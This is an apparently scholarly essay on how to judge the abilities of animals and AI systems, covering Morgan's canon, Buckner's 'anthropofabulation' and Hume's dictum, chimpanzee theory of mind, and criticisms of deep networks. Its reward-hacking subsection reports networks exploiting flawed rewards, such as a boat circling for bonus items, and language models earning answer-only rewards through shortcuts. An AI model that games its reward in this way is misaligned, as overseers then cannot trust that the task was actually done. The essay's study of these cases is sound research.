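A trained network's procedures have no obvious place on Morgan's scale. People who offer a low explanation of a language model's success tend to have in mind a lookup table that stores each question with its answer, word statistics that record which words tend to follow which, or a set of heuristics (rules of thumb that each work in a limited range of cases). One could instead call an explanation lower if its complete description is shorter, whatever kind of process it describes.

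These orderings can rank explanations differently even for addition. A table for adding any two whole numbers from 0 to 999 needs a million entries. Looking up an entry takes hardly any intelligence, so the table is the lowest explanation when ranked by kind of operation. The school method of adding columns and carrying works for numbers of any length and takes only a few lines to write down, so it ranks far lower than the table by length of description. A set of heuristics might take longer to describe than the school method even if each rule is simpler than carrying. A researcher would have to choose an ordering before applying Morgan's canon, which doesn't help with that choice.

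The order in which a network learns solutions is no better guide. Gilestro, a neurobiologist, describes work by Nanda and colleagues (2023) on a network that learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. The network first memorised examples and later changed to a compact algorithm based on trigonometry, which most people would not consider simpler than memorising.

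Size rules out some low explanations. Gilestro calculates that Llama 3.1 70B, a language model whose weights are public, takes up about 140 gigabytes, while its training text was between 4 and 15 terabytes. The model is 30 to 100 times smaller than the text, so it can't be a table of everything it was trained on. As Gilestro says, it could still have memorised many particular test questions, which models certainly do. The size difference doesn't show understanding either, because an ordinary file-compression program also makes text smaller.

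Word statistics are harder to classify. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion pairs of words, which a computer could store, but about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five, and no collection of text contains more than a tiny fraction of those. A program therefore can't predict the next word after a long passage just by counting which words followed that passage before. It has to estimate which words are likely. Saying that the program "computes the statistics of text" describes the problem it solves, which is Marr's computational level, but leaves open whether the procedure is a table, a set of heuristics or something we would call reasoning.

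The phrase offers a real alternative to reasoning as an explanation if it means that the model uses only surface patterns of which words occur together, and researchers can test that claim. Gilestro cites an experiment by Li and colleagues (2022), who trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello without ever giving it the board. A probe could still recover the positions of the pieces from the model's activations. The model might not use this information, but the result is hard to explain if the model contains only records of which moves tend to occur together.

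De Waal's argument about similar motives and Sober's count of evolutionary changes both depend on shared ancestry, which networks clearly lack with us, so neither gives any reason to think that a network that answers like a person works like one. The case for low explanations is also weaker for networks. Shettleworth can point out that conditioning is widespread among animals, but nobody has a comparable survey of which mechanisms are common in networks, because researchers have reverse-engineered relatively few of the things networks do.

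### What training on human text changes

A language model does have another connection with people, because developers train it on human writing. The training rewards the model for continuing a text as a person would, so we should expect it to produce apologies and jokes whether or not the process behind them resembles the one in a person. Human-like output is therefore weaker evidence of a human-like mechanism in a language model than in a system never trained on human text.

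A model's reports of experience are the clearest case. People often write about pain and joy, so a model trained to continue their writing will learn to produce such sentences. Grzankowski and colleagues generally criticize this style of argument, but they accept that here the training plausibly explains the reports completely and competes with the explanation that the model has experiences. The reports are therefore very weak evidence for or against the model having experiences.

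But the same training may reward a model for learning about whatever produced the text. Hussain and colleagues argue that people had motives when they wrote, so a model that represents those motives could predict their words better. In a small-scale example that Gilestro also cites, Karvonen (2024) trained a model on written records of chess games and could recover the board position and an estimate of the players' skill from the model's activations. The records stated neither directly. Both help predict the next move, because weak and strong players choose differently from the same position.

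Karvonen's result shows that the model had learned what the players' moves depended on, but it doesn't show that the model chose moves by going through the steps a player goes through. For example, training on a text that contains "36 + 59 = 95" rewards the model for writing 95, however it gets there. If the text also shows the carrying, training rewards the model for writing those lines too, but still not for using any particular process to produce them. Training on human text therefore gives us reason to expect that a capable model represents many of the things people write about, including people, but less reason to expect that it processes them as people do.

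Critics sometimes make the blanket objection that a model has simply memorised the answers from its training data. Hussain and colleagues reply that these critics rarely show how much a model relies on memory or why remembering should conflict with thinking, since people also rely on memory in tasks that supposedly test reasoning. Gilestro distinguishes this objection from ordinary checks, such as testing a model on problems written after its training ended. If the model solves those problems, anyone who still attributes this to memorisation has to explain which memorised text helped.

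### "Just a next-token predictor"

The best-known argument for a low default starts from training too. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a language model produces text one token at a time. Hussain and colleagues discuss the claim that it is "just" a next-token predictor and so can't really think. Spelled out for reasoning, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Developers train a language model to predict the next token.
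2. So predicting the next token is all the model does.
3. Nothing that only predicts the next token can reason.
4. So the model doesn't reason.

The first premise is true of the initial training, which used most of the data and computing power when Hussain and colleagues wrote in 2025. But they point out that developers usually then train the model further, using human ratings of its answers or automatic rewards, for instance for correct solutions. Models today have therefore often been trained to do more than predict text. Automatically rewarding correct solutions makes the biggest difference, because it can favour a solution unlike anything a person wrote.

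The second premise is an inference from what training rewards to what the finished system does. Hussain and colleagues answer with a deliberately silly parallel, that humans are "just next-child producers" because evolution favoured whatever led our ancestors to leave descendants. Nobody concludes from this that humans can't reason. Hussain and colleagues admit that the parallel is imperfect, since our ancestors had to compete for resources in an environment that was perhaps richer than a body of text. The parallel shows that a simple objective can produce a complicated system, but not that predicting text has done so.

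The second premise is true if read literally, because the model's output at each step is a prediction of the next token, whatever happens inside the model. But the third premise is then no longer plausible. Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of a text that reads "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". Predicting the next word here means completing a logical argument. A model could complete this one from memory because the sentence is famous, but it would have more trouble relying on memory if the text were about invented creatures with invented properties. The third premise works only if "predicts" already means "predicts without reasoning", and then the argument assumes its conclusion.

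Grzankowski and colleagues also propose two conditions any argument of this type must meet. First, the debunking explanation must compete with the mental one. We can explain why a woman reached for a glass by describing her neurons or by saying she was thirsty, and most people accept both. Someone who thinks "it multiplies matrices" rules out "it reasons" should explain why the corresponding inference fails for people.

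The second condition is that the debunking explanation must be better. Its supposed advantage is parsimony, but parsimony decides between explanations only if they are otherwise equally good. "It was trained to predict tokens" fits any output a model could produce, right or wrong, and so predicts none of them in particular. The hypothesis that a model can reason about other people's beliefs predicts that if it solves one puzzle in which a character doesn't know that someone has moved an object, it should also solve puzzles with a different story. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that a prediction of failure on the new stories would come from a separate hypothesis, that the model matches superficial patterns, rather than from the training explanation. Next-token training is compatible with both hypotheses.

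This seems right, and it makes the sceptic's position more interesting, because researchers can test for superficial pattern matching. Grzankowski and colleagues go further and defend what they call modest inflationism. They treat people's readiness to say that chatbots believe and want things as defeasible evidence for using those words, provided we understand them in an undemanding way. A belief, for example, might be any internal state that has a content and plays the right causal role. The appeal to what people readily say is the weaker part of this view. People readily said that Hans could count, and Grzankowski and colleagues mention that even very simple chatbots, such as ELIZA from the 1960s, can fool their users. To find out whether a network has an internal state with the right causal role, researchers need to intervene on its activations.

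### Reasons for restraint

One can reject the "just" argument and still be careful with words like "believes". Murray Shanahan, a cognitive roboticist, advises such care but doesn't claim that a system built around a language model could never have beliefs. He compares two prompts. A model will probably continue "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", and "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little star". We are asking for a fact in the first case and a line of verse in the second, but the model's task is to supply likely words in both. On its own, it can't check the first answer against the world.

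Shanahan argues that belief requires being able to check a claim against the world and revise it, as someone who believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda can look at a map and change her mind. He therefore thinks that "belief" becomes less misleading when a model is part of a larger system that consults outside sources or acts in the world and corrects itself. Many current products combine a model with search and other tools, so by his reasoning the case for restraint is weaker for them than for a model alone. Gilestro draws a similar distinction and makes his strongest claims about whole systems, and very few about a model fresh from its initial training.

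Shanahan treats reasoning differently from belief because the validity of a logical argument doesn't depend on what its words refer to, so a language model's lack of contact with the world is no objection to saying that it reasons. He is concerned with whether we can trust its reasoning. A theorem-proving program reaches its conclusions by following the rules of logic, whereas a language model may produce something that only looks like a valid argument. To trust the model fully, he says, we would have to find a mechanism inside it that follows the rules. That is a sensible requirement before relying on a model's proofs without checking them, but it would be too strict as a test of whether a model can reason at all, since people who reason well also make invalid arguments.

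### Is "mere mimicry" the simpler explanation?

Gilestro tries to turn the appeal to simplicity against the sceptics. He argues that anyone who says a system only mimics intelligence is claiming that it behaves like an intelligent one but lacks some further property. If the sceptic can't say what that property is, she has added an invisible entity to her account, which violates Ockham's razor. Gilestro also argues in terms of probability that if the evidence about behaviour and mechanism is equally likely with and without the missing property, no observation could change the sceptic's mind.

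Gilestro also gives a human example. In 1772, Boston printers refused to publish the poems of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman, because they did not believe she had written them. Eighteen prominent men questioned her and attested that she had. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". According to Gilestro, Jefferson had no technical fault to point to, and no poem she wrote could have changed his verdict. Gilestro stresses that the comparison with language models concerns only the form of the argument.

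Gilestro argues that unless some property is missing, mimicking intelligence is doing the same thing. This works against a sceptic like Jefferson, but "mimicry" often refers to an ordinary difference in mechanism. Hans looked as if he could count, but the questioners' movements explained his scores without any appeal to a missing invisible essence. Gilestro is right about outputs, yet two systems can produce the same outputs by different steps, as the many formulas for XOR show. "Mimicry" may then be a fair name for what one of them does if its steps fail in cases that nobody has tried yet.

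Gilestro accepts that a sceptic who says in advance which evidence would distinguish the real ability from the imitation is "doing science". He cites a bumblebee experiment by Loukola and colleagues (2017) that shows how to do this. Bees watched a demonstrator roll one of the farther balls to a target for a sugar reward. If the observers had only been imitating, they should have chosen the same ball, but when tested alone they rolled the closest one. The two hypotheses predicted different choices, so the bees' behaviour could decide between them without an appeal to parsimony.

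To explore how much a system's origin should count, Gilestro imagines that the same language model, with its behaviour and internal representations unchanged, had arrived on a probe from another planet. He suspects that many people would then be readier to call it intelligent. He concedes that a system's history is evidence, but it may deserve more weight here than he gives it. We know that our own models learned from human text, so human-like answers from them are much less surprising than they would be from a machine of unknown origin. This is a reason to rely less on how human the answers sound and more on how the models handle new problems and respond to interventions.

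Gilestro concludes that the default has shifted, so that anyone who flatly denies that language models are intelligent must now provide evidence. By "intelligent" he means able to achieve goals flexibly in a wide range of environments, and he leaves open whether the models are conscious or whether their words have meaning for them. On that definition, flat denial does need an argument, but so does flat attribution, for the same reasons that made denial a poor null hypothesis for the dog. Gilestro asks sceptics to name a feasible test before the results arrive, and to accept the same result as evidence of intelligence in a human or an animal. Believers could reasonably be asked to name in advance the failures that would change their minds, and to judge humans and animals by the same standard. Applying the standard equally to humans is the hardest requirement to meet, because it depends on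 knowing how well people do on the test.

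## Anthropofabulation: measuring others against an exaggerated picture of humans

To test whether an animal or a network has an ability, researchers must first decide what counts as having it. They often take humans as the standard, and they can be wrong about humans. Buckner, in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013), coined the word "anthropofabulation" for holding non-human systems to a standard based on an exaggerated view of what humans do. For example, a psychologist might say that an animal remembers an event only if it can replay the event accurately in its mind. People often fail that test, because human memory fills gaps with invented details.

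### Three forms of anthropocentrism

Buckner distinguishes three ways of wrongly taking humans as the standard. Methodological anthropocentrism means giving animals tasks that humans are good at, or that come straight from human psychology, without considering what the animal is good at or how it lives. Evaluative anthropocentrism is the tendency to find animals intelligent or interesting only if they behave like us. Semantic anthropocentrism means fixing the meaning of a vague psychological term at the human level.

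Buckner explains the third form by analogy with the word "bald". Someone who has just been thinking of Patrick Stewart may set a stricter standard for baldness than someone who has been thinking of Cher. Terms such as "episodic memory" also have many borderline cases, and a researcher thinking of human memory may set the standard at the human level.

Setting the bar for a term at the human level can be reasonable, especially if the term comes from human psychology. It becomes anthropofabulation when the researcher also has an inflated idea of what humans do. People tend to have such an idea, since they give careful reasons for things they did on a whim and are overconfident about their own abilities. Buckner also cites a meta-analysis by Malle, Knobe and Nelson, which found that people are more likely to explain their own behaviour by beliefs and desires, and other people's by background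 and circumstances. He suggests that humans may differ in the same way when explaining their own behaviour and that of animals, but this is a guess, because the studies covered only explanations of human behaviour.

### Do chimpanzees have a theory of mind?

Buckner's main example is the dispute over whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, the capacity to represent others' mental states, such as what they see, want or believe. Premack and Woodruff raised the question in 1978. They showed a language-trained chimpanzee pictures of people with a problem, such as a shuttered door, and she was reasonably good at choosing a picture of the solution, such as a key. But *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* notes that she may only have associated doors with keys.

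Experiments on competition for food produced better evidence. *Vicarious representation* describes the key experiment, in which a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee competed for two pieces of food, one of which only the subordinate could see. The subordinate strongly preferred that piece. Some researchers disputed the result, but others replicated it with better controls. But in cooperative tasks, chimpanzees have mostly failed to take account of what their partners can see.

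Both sides accept these findings but still disagree. Penn and Povinelli argued in 2007 that there was no evidence of "anything remotely resembling" a theory of mind in any nonhuman animal. Call and Tomasello concluded in 2008 that chimpanzees have a theory of mind in a broad sense, but probably not in the narrow sense of understanding that others can have false beliefs (quoted in *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding*).

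Penn and Povinelli make a serious argument that a chimpanzee could avoid food a dominant has looked at without having any idea of seeing. It can't observe what a rival sees or knows, but it can observe the rival's posture, where its eyes point, and whether anything stands between its eyes and the food. It could then sort such cues into classes and learn what usually follows each. Sceptics call this behaviour-reading and accept that it takes a sophisticated mind. They reserve "theory of mind" for the ability to reason about what a mental state causes across very different situations. If chimpanzees understood seeing in that way, we would expect them to use that understanding when they cooperate as well as when they compete, so the mixed results fit behaviour-reading rather well. By Buckner's account, Povinelli condemns methodological and evaluative anthropocentrism and wants psychologists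 to study chimpanzees for their own sake, not as lesser humans.

Penn and Povinelli write *ms* for an internal state that carries information about another animal's mental state. A state qualifies if it varies with the other's mental state "in a generally reliable manner". Buckner objects that this definition doesn't say how reliable the link must be, or in how many kinds of situation it must hold. Requiring perfect reliability would be too strict, since people misread each other too.

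What works best for the animal doesn't settle the matter either. In an invented example, a subordinate meets a dominant 100 times, and the dominant is angry in five of those meetings. One subordinate flees 30 times, including all five times the dominant is angry. Another flees only six times, four of them rightly, and misses one angry dominant. The second animal judges 97 meetings correctly and the first only 75. But if an attack is fifty times as bad as an unnecessary flight, the first does better, with a total harm of 25 compared with 52. The first animal's low reliability could come from sensible caution rather than a poor grasp of anger. We therefore can't tell from the phrase "generally reliable" whether both animals represent anger or only the second.

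Buckner adds two levels to the notation to make the choice explicit. Plain *ms* leaves the required reliability vague, *ms+* requires typical human performance, and *ms++* requires the highest ranges of human performance. Insisting on *ms+* is semantic anthropocentrism, while anthropofabulation is insisting that only *ms++* is the genuine ability.

Povinelli had already answered a similar charge by saying that he accepts degrees of theory of mind. Buckner replies that animals can differ both in which parts of the ability they have and in how reliably they use each part. Povinelli accepts the first kind of difference, since he would credit a chimpanzee that robustly represented what others see even if it represented nothing about their beliefs. But for each part, according to Buckner, he demands reliability across situations at the top of the human range. Povinelli has also conceded that people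 don't use this kind of reasoning "most of the time" in everyday social life, and even that adults often approach social situations in "more chimp-like ways than young children". If so, his standard excludes much of what people do when they understand each other.

This is a fair criticism of the definition, but the charge of exaggeration needs more evidence. Penn and Povinelli expect human children to pass their tests by about the age of five. If most five-year-olds did pass, the standard would be *ms+*, and the sceptics would be guilty of semantic anthropocentrism at most. Buckner points out that many of these tests have never been run. Running them on children would do more than another chimpanzee experiment to settle whether the standard is inflated.

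The comparisons that researchers have run were often unequal. Buckner reports a 2007 review by Boesch, who found that nearly every experiment on theory of mind favoured the humans in some way:

- The chimpanzees were captive, while the humans lived freely.
- The humans dealt with members of their own species, and the chimpanzees with members of another.
- The children had a parent nearby, and the apes did not.
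- The humans worked with familiar materials, and the apes with unfamiliar ones.

A subject's past experience may matter a good deal in tests of theory of mind, though someone who thinks that people apply a general theory of mind everywhere would not expect it to. Povinelli and Eddy reported in 1996 that their chimpanzees failed a range of tasks. In 2008, Bulloch and colleagues reported that theirs passed some of the same tasks, and speculated that their chimpanzees had more experience of working with people.

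### Hume's dictum

Buckner takes his remedy from the philosopher David Hume, who wrote in 1739 that if a hypothesis explains a mental operation common to humans and animals, "we must apply the same hypothesis to both". Hume was criticising philosophers who explained human thought by reasoning too refined for animals, children or even ordinary adults. Buckner's example is Descartes, who credited people with elaborate rational faculties and regarded animals as automata.

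Read literally, Hume's dictum applies only to operations that humans and chimpanzees share, so it can't help when the question is whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind at all. Buckner therefore extends it to any vague term that could reasonably cover both species. For instance, everyone might agree that a theory of mind helps predict what others will do, that humans are especially good at it, and that it works by representing mental states. Stricter and looser definitions fit all of these claims, and the extended dictum limits how researchers may choose among them.

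Researchers who compare humans with another species should choose criteria that they can apply fairly to both, which usually rules out asking the subject to describe its thoughts. They should also be equally sceptical of both, and as ready to explain away a person's report as an animal's success. For example, psychologists have long tested human memory by asking people whether they "remember" an event or merely "know" that it happened, and have taken "remember" to mean that the person is consciously replaying the event. But patients who confabulate also report remembering events that never took place.

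Finally, typical people, including children, should be able to meet the criteria. The dictum has the most force here, but it is also hardest to apply, because the result depends on the age chosen for comparison. Chimpanzees will almost certainly share whatever six-month-old babies have, but no animal will qualify if the comparison is with twenty-year-olds. As a rule of thumb, Buckner proposes looking at children too young to have had experience and teaching that researchers would find difficult to give an animal. He admits that this age will differ from one ability to another, and that the age at which children begin to understand false beliefs seems to vary between cultures.

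Several definitions may remain plausible. Buckner suggests comparing them by scope (how many cases a term applies to) and explanatory power (how much the term tells us about those cases). For example, defining swimming as what Olympic finalists do would let us say a lot about stroke technique, but the definition would cover hardly anyone and tell us nothing about how a dog or an ordinary bather stays afloat. The strict definition of theory of mind has the same weakness if people seldom do what it requires. It also forces sceptics to put everything else an animal does under "behaviour-reading", a category loose enough to explain nearly any result after the fact.

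Scope and power don't always settle which definition is better, because nobody has specified how much of one is worth giving up for the other. That depends on what the researcher wants to explain. Someone studying political intrigue may need the strict definition, while someone studying how most social life works will want a looser one. Researchers can give each definition its own term, as with *ms+* and *ms++*, as long as they don't claim that either is the only genuine theory of mind.

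Some abilities may really be uniquely human, and Hume's dictum allows researchers to say so. If typical people do something under fair conditions and chimpanzees don't, a definition that separates the two is legitimate. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli argued in 2008 that the demanding form of mental reasoning made language and cumulative culture possible, and they may be right. Even Call and Tomasello thought that chimpanzees probably don't understand false beliefs. Researchers can report a real difference between species without denying what the species have in common.

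Buckner thinks that the dictum and the weak reading of Morgan's canon work together, since researchers use the dictum to choose a criterion and the canon to judge whether an animal has met it. The two are compatible, but researchers could make that judgment by weighing the evidence instead, as Fitzpatrick recommends, and would then need only the dictum.

### Four criticisms of deep networks

Buckner applied the idea to deep neural networks in an article published online in 2021 and in print in 2023. Critics had given four reasons for thinking that these networks work quite unlike human minds: they need too much training data, they misclassify odd images, nobody can see why they produce the outputs they do, and they exploit flaws in their rewards without learning the task. Buckner answers each criticism by examining human performance more closely. He doesn't try to show that networks resemble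 human minds, and he leaves aside language, causal reasoning and the transfer of skills to very different tasks, where the critics' case may be stronger.

#### Too much training data

Programmers usually trained image-recognition networks on ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled pictures. The Go program AlphaGo learned from 160,000 recorded games and then played more than 100 million against itself, while its human opponent Lee Sedol could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. Critics also point out that a person can learn to recognise and draw a new written character from one example.

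Buckner replies that we undercount what people learn from. Human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve images a second, so a baby who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets 6,000 to 7,200 views of it. The brain also replays experiences during sleep and daydreaming, and recordings from sleeping rats suggest that they explore routes through a maze they never took. Buckner concludes that ten minutes with a toy could fairly count as tens of thousands of training examples. An adult who learns a character at one glance has also had years of practice with other characters.

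It does seem wrong to count the toy as a single example. But thousands of similar views of one toy probably teach less than single views of thousands of toys, so counting every view may unfairly favor the network. The argument is also weaker for Go, because counting every position as an example raises both AlphaGo's total and Lee's. To match 100 million games by replay alone, Lee would have had to go over each of his 50,000 games 2,000 times.

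Language models have made the difference larger. Gilestro put the training text of Llama 3.1 70B at 4 terabytes or more, which is nearly 700 billion words at six bytes a word. Someone who heard 30,000 words a day for twenty years would hear about 220 million, roughly 3,000 times fewer. The size of the training set reflects how developers train models and doesn't show that a network needs that much text to learn grammar, since much of the text is about subjects that any one person knows nothing about. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, reviews evidence that models can learn the hierarchical structure of sentences from amounts of text that a child might plausibly encounter, though he calls the evidence tentative.

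#### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a network go wrong. In a well-known case, a network classified a picture as a panda with 57.7% confidence, then as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after researchers added a pattern too faint for people to see. Other examples, called fooling images, look like meaningless patterns to people, but networks confidently label them as familiar objects. Critics concluded that the networks had never learned what pandas or other objects look like.

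Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could tell how a network had labeled fooling images. In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 of these images, each with the label given by AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network, and a label drawn at random from the other 47 images. Asked to guess which label was AlexNet's, they were right 74% of the time. Since the random label might have been easy to reject, a second experiment paired the network's top-ranked label with its second-ranked one, such as "bagel" with "pretzel" for a round golden blob. Later experiments offered all 48 labels at once, or used images that look like television static, or handwritten digits with a few altered pixels.

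Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people agreed with the network more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate how often people agreed with the network.

| Task | People above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
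| Network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| All 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| "Television static", eight images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |

The row with 48 labels shows how much the choice of measure matters. Someone who guesses blindly on 48 images has about a 26% chance of matching the network at least twice, which counted as above chance, and a 37% chance of matching it exactly once. The measure also counted half of the people with exactly one match, so about 45% of people guessing blindly would have counted as agreeing with the network. In the two versions with 48 labels, none of the 335 participants matched the network on half or more of the images.

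Dujmović and colleagues also ran new experiments. For ten of the images, they asked people to choose between the network's label and three others that shared an obvious visual feature with the image. For example, the network called an image containing a bright orange curve a volcano, and the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, when chance was 25%, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. The network had been more than 99% confident with all 1,000 of its labels available.

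Buckner cites Zhou and Firestone as showing that people can guess the network's labels "with high accuracy", and infers that networks may capture how things look to us at a basic level. A person can say that an inkblot looks like a duck but isn't one, whereas the network had to pick a label from its list and couldn't answer "none of these". Critics should allow for that difference in the task. But little of the high accuracy remains after the reanalysis, and people seem to have relied mainly on colour and rough shape. The rebuttal therefore shows that the original comparison was unfair, but not that networks and people see alike. Buckner also mentions evidence that networks respond in these images to useful features that people don't use, in which case some of their odd labels may not be mistakes.

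Language models can also be sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play rock-paper-scissors with the letters J, Q and Z in place of the usual options, because earlier work had found that models favour some of those options over others. Before counting this against the models, we should check whether people also favour some options.

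#### Opacity

Buckner doubts that asking people why they made a decision is as informative as it seems. Critics see it as an advantage over deep networks, which may contain billions of adjustable numbers and whose particular decisions, they complain, nobody can explain. In some patients, surgeons have cut the connections between the two halves of the brain. If an experimenter shows the instruction to get up and walk only to the right half, the patient gets up. When asked why, the patient answers with the left half, which handles most speech but hasn't seen the instruction, and may say something like "I wanted to go into the kitchen to get a Coke". People with intact brains also make up reasons. In experiments on choice blindness, people choose one of several items, the experimenter secretly hands them a different one, and most of them readily explain why they chose it.

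Buckner distinguishes between two things people may want from an explanation: what caused a decision and why it was a good one. We tend to assume that a person's stated reasons provide both. Ehsan and colleagues built a system that gave human-sounding reasons for a network's moves in the video game Frogger, although the reasons had no causal connection with the moves. Users preferred these reasons to more accurate accounts.

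This removes one supposed advantage of people, but it doesn't settle what we should require of a network. Buckner acknowledges that there may be good reasons to ask for more than we get from people. For example, a hospital has a problem if it can't find out why its software chose a dose, even if doctors explain their own choices badly.

Researchers can inspect every part of a neural network, but this does not necessarily make it less opaque than a brain. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues found many explanations that perfectly fitted even their tiny networks. Nobody can count how many explanations would fit a human brain, so it is unclear whether brains are more or less opaque in this respect.

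#### Reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from a signal that rewards success. The signal may fail to capture what the programmers wanted, and when a program exploits that gap, it is called reward hacking. OpenAI trained a network on a boat-racing game in which the score also rose when the boat collected bonus items. The network learned to turn in tight circles, collecting the same items as they reappeared, and never finished the race. Another network, which had to move a simulated cheetah forward, learned to flop along on its back. Critics saw such behavior as a sign that these systems don't understand their tasks.

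Buckner answers that people do the same. Players of Fallout 4 found that they earned a little experience each time they built a statue, and some built and dismantled copper baseball players for twelve hours on end. Outside games, people chase credit scores, grades and citation counts while neglecting what these should measure. In the case of Fallout 4, we blame the designers, who then change the rewards, rather than concluding that the players failed to understand the game.

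Buckner is right that exploiting a reward doesn't by itself show a lack of understanding. But we have other evidence about the human players, who could presumably explain what the game is about and play it normally if a friend asked. For the boat, we have only its driving in circles, which would look the same whether or not the network had learned anything about racing. A researcher could find out more by rewarding the network for finishing the race and seeing whether it learns faster than an untrained one, or by looking in its activations for information about the course.

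The issue now also arises with language models. Hussain and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers often train these models with automatic rewards for correct solutions. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model gets the same reward for sound reasoning as for a lucky shortcut. Showing that students also take shortcuts when teachers mark only their final answers wouldn't tell us whether the model had reasoned soundly or taken a shortcut.

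### Describing people as language models

Buckner's replies all lower our estimate of people, and we can lower it too far. Someone who learns that people make up reasons and chase rewards may conclude that human thought is only pattern completion. Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, gives that name to the biased belief that human cognition works like a large language model. He thinks it could arise by analogy, as people notice that models talk like us and infer that we think like them. In his view, it could also arise through vocabulary, as terms such as "prompting" and "next-token prediction" become ordinary ways to describe the mind.

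This inference fails for the same reason as the inference from human-like output to a human-like mechanism: similar sentences can come from different processes. Capraro accepts that people predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned, but he objects to treating these partial similarities as a general account of human thinking. He worries, for example, that a doctor who thinks of patients mainly as sources of text may overlook how ill a fluent patient looks. These concerns are hypotheses, and Capraro says there is no direct evidence yet of how common the bias is or what effects it has.

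Hume's dictum also gives some protection against an overly unflattering view of people, because it requires an accurate one. For example, a split-brain patient's invented reason shows that people can confabulate, but not how often an ordinary person's reasons are wrong.

### Would typical people pass?

Sohail and colleagues tested people and language models on mentalising, which is using others' beliefs and intentions to guide one's own choices. In one part of the experiment, participants played rock-paper-scissors against computer opponents at three levels of sophistication, with 40 rounds at each level. The simplest opponent doesn't reason about the other player at all. The next tracks what you have played and counters it. The most sophisticated assumes that you are tracking it in turn. If it has often played rock, it predicts that you will play paper, so it plays scissors, and you have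 to think one step further and play rock.

GPT-5, a model from August 2025, scored higher than people against every opponent. It was also the only group that did better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. Sohail and colleagues fitted a model of the players' reasoning to their choices to estimate whether they were thinking one step further than the opponent. GPT-5 adapted in this way to all three opponents. People adapted clearly to the simplest and partly to the next, but showed no sign of adapting to the most sophisticated.

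If we define mentalising as adapting to all three opponents, typical people in this study didn't meet the criterion. Under Hume's dictum, we therefore couldn't use it to decide who "really" mentalises. An animal or a smaller model that fails against the third opponent fails where people do too. The criterion also has little explanatory power to make up for its narrow scope, since none of the correlations between adapting correctly and scoring well was significant after correction for multiple tests. DeepSeek, another language model, adapted to the opponents in much the same pattern as people but scored lower.

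GPT-5's success doesn't show that it mentalises better than people in general. The conditions were unequal, as in the comparisons Boesch describes, but here they favoured the machine. The models saw a record of the last ten rounds before every choice and had no time limit, while people had three seconds and had to rely on memory. People also faced all three opponents in turn, whereas each run of a model faced only one. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that giving people the same record, or the models the same limits, would make the comparison stronger. With the record and more time, people might well adapt to the third opponent, which would mean that they had failed because of limits on memory or speed. If they still didn't adapt, that would be better evidence that most people don't reason at this depth.

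## Auxiliary oversight: when failure does not show a missing ability

In the final version of their paper, published in March 2026, Millière and Rathkopf define auxiliary oversight as the tendency to overlook the possibility that a model failed a test because of an auxiliary factor, not because it lacks the competence being tested. If people played rock-paper-scissors badly under a three-second limit, most of us would want to see them play without it before concluding that they can't think several steps ahead. Researchers don't always take the same care when a language model fails.

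Their earlier workshop paper, *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024), defined the bias more narrowly, as assuming that failures *always* show a missing competence. Hardly anyone would defend "always", and the new definition also covers researchers who simply never thought of an auxiliary factor. The workshop paper called this bias "Type-I anthropocentrism" and used "Type-II" for what is now mechanistic chauvinism, denying a system an ability because its mechanism differs from the human one. These labels are unrelated to Type I and Type II errors in statistics. If the null hypothesis is that the model lacks the ability, both biases lead to Type II errors.

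In the final version, Millière and Rathkopf also define competence by what a system can do under "fair testing conditions", instead of the workshop paper's "ideal conditions". They wanted to exclude luck, as when the right answers happen to be common words. GPT-4's success with lists of 30 letters was probably this kind of luck, so those lists weren't a fair test of counting.

A test can be unfair to a model because the model gets less help than people do, or because the test includes a step that is trivial for people and hard for the model. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, describe an example of the second problem in animals, a test of whether dogs can keep track of hidden objects. An experimenter puts a treat in a container, moves the container to a place the dog can't see, leaves the treat there and shows the dog the empty container.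 Dogs often failed to find the treat, and early researchers concluded that they lacked the ability. Later research showed that the container distracted the dogs, and they followed it instead of the treat. Several other tests now suggest that dogs do have the ability.

### Can anyone refute a claim of competence?

Researchers could check the excuse that the dogs' defenders gave, but other excuses are harder to test. Suppose someone claims that his dog can do long division and blames its failures on boredom, then on its paws, then on the noise in the room. If he can blame every failure on an auxiliary factor, no result could count against his claim. This is the main objection to the idea of auxiliary oversight. The definition is open to it because Millière and Rathkopf speak of a "persistent possibility", which can never be fully ruled out.

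The linguist Roni Katzir avoids the problem by holding that whenever models fail, "it is their competence that is at fault" (quoted in Hu and Levy, 2023, *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*). Hu and Levy take his reason to be that a model's weights and the preceding text completely determine the probabilities it gives to the next word. Extra time does not help the model, whereas a person who misreads a sentence can go back and try again.

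Katzir is right that a model doesn't get tired or nervous. But the same weights can produce a right answer to one version of a question and a wrong answer to another, and someone still has to decide which answer shows what the model can do. Models can also now use extra time by writing out intermediate steps.

A better response to the objection is to make the excuse risky. Anyone who blames an auxiliary factor should be willing to do four things:

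1. Name the factor before seeing the new results.
2. Remove it and leave the rest of the task as it was.
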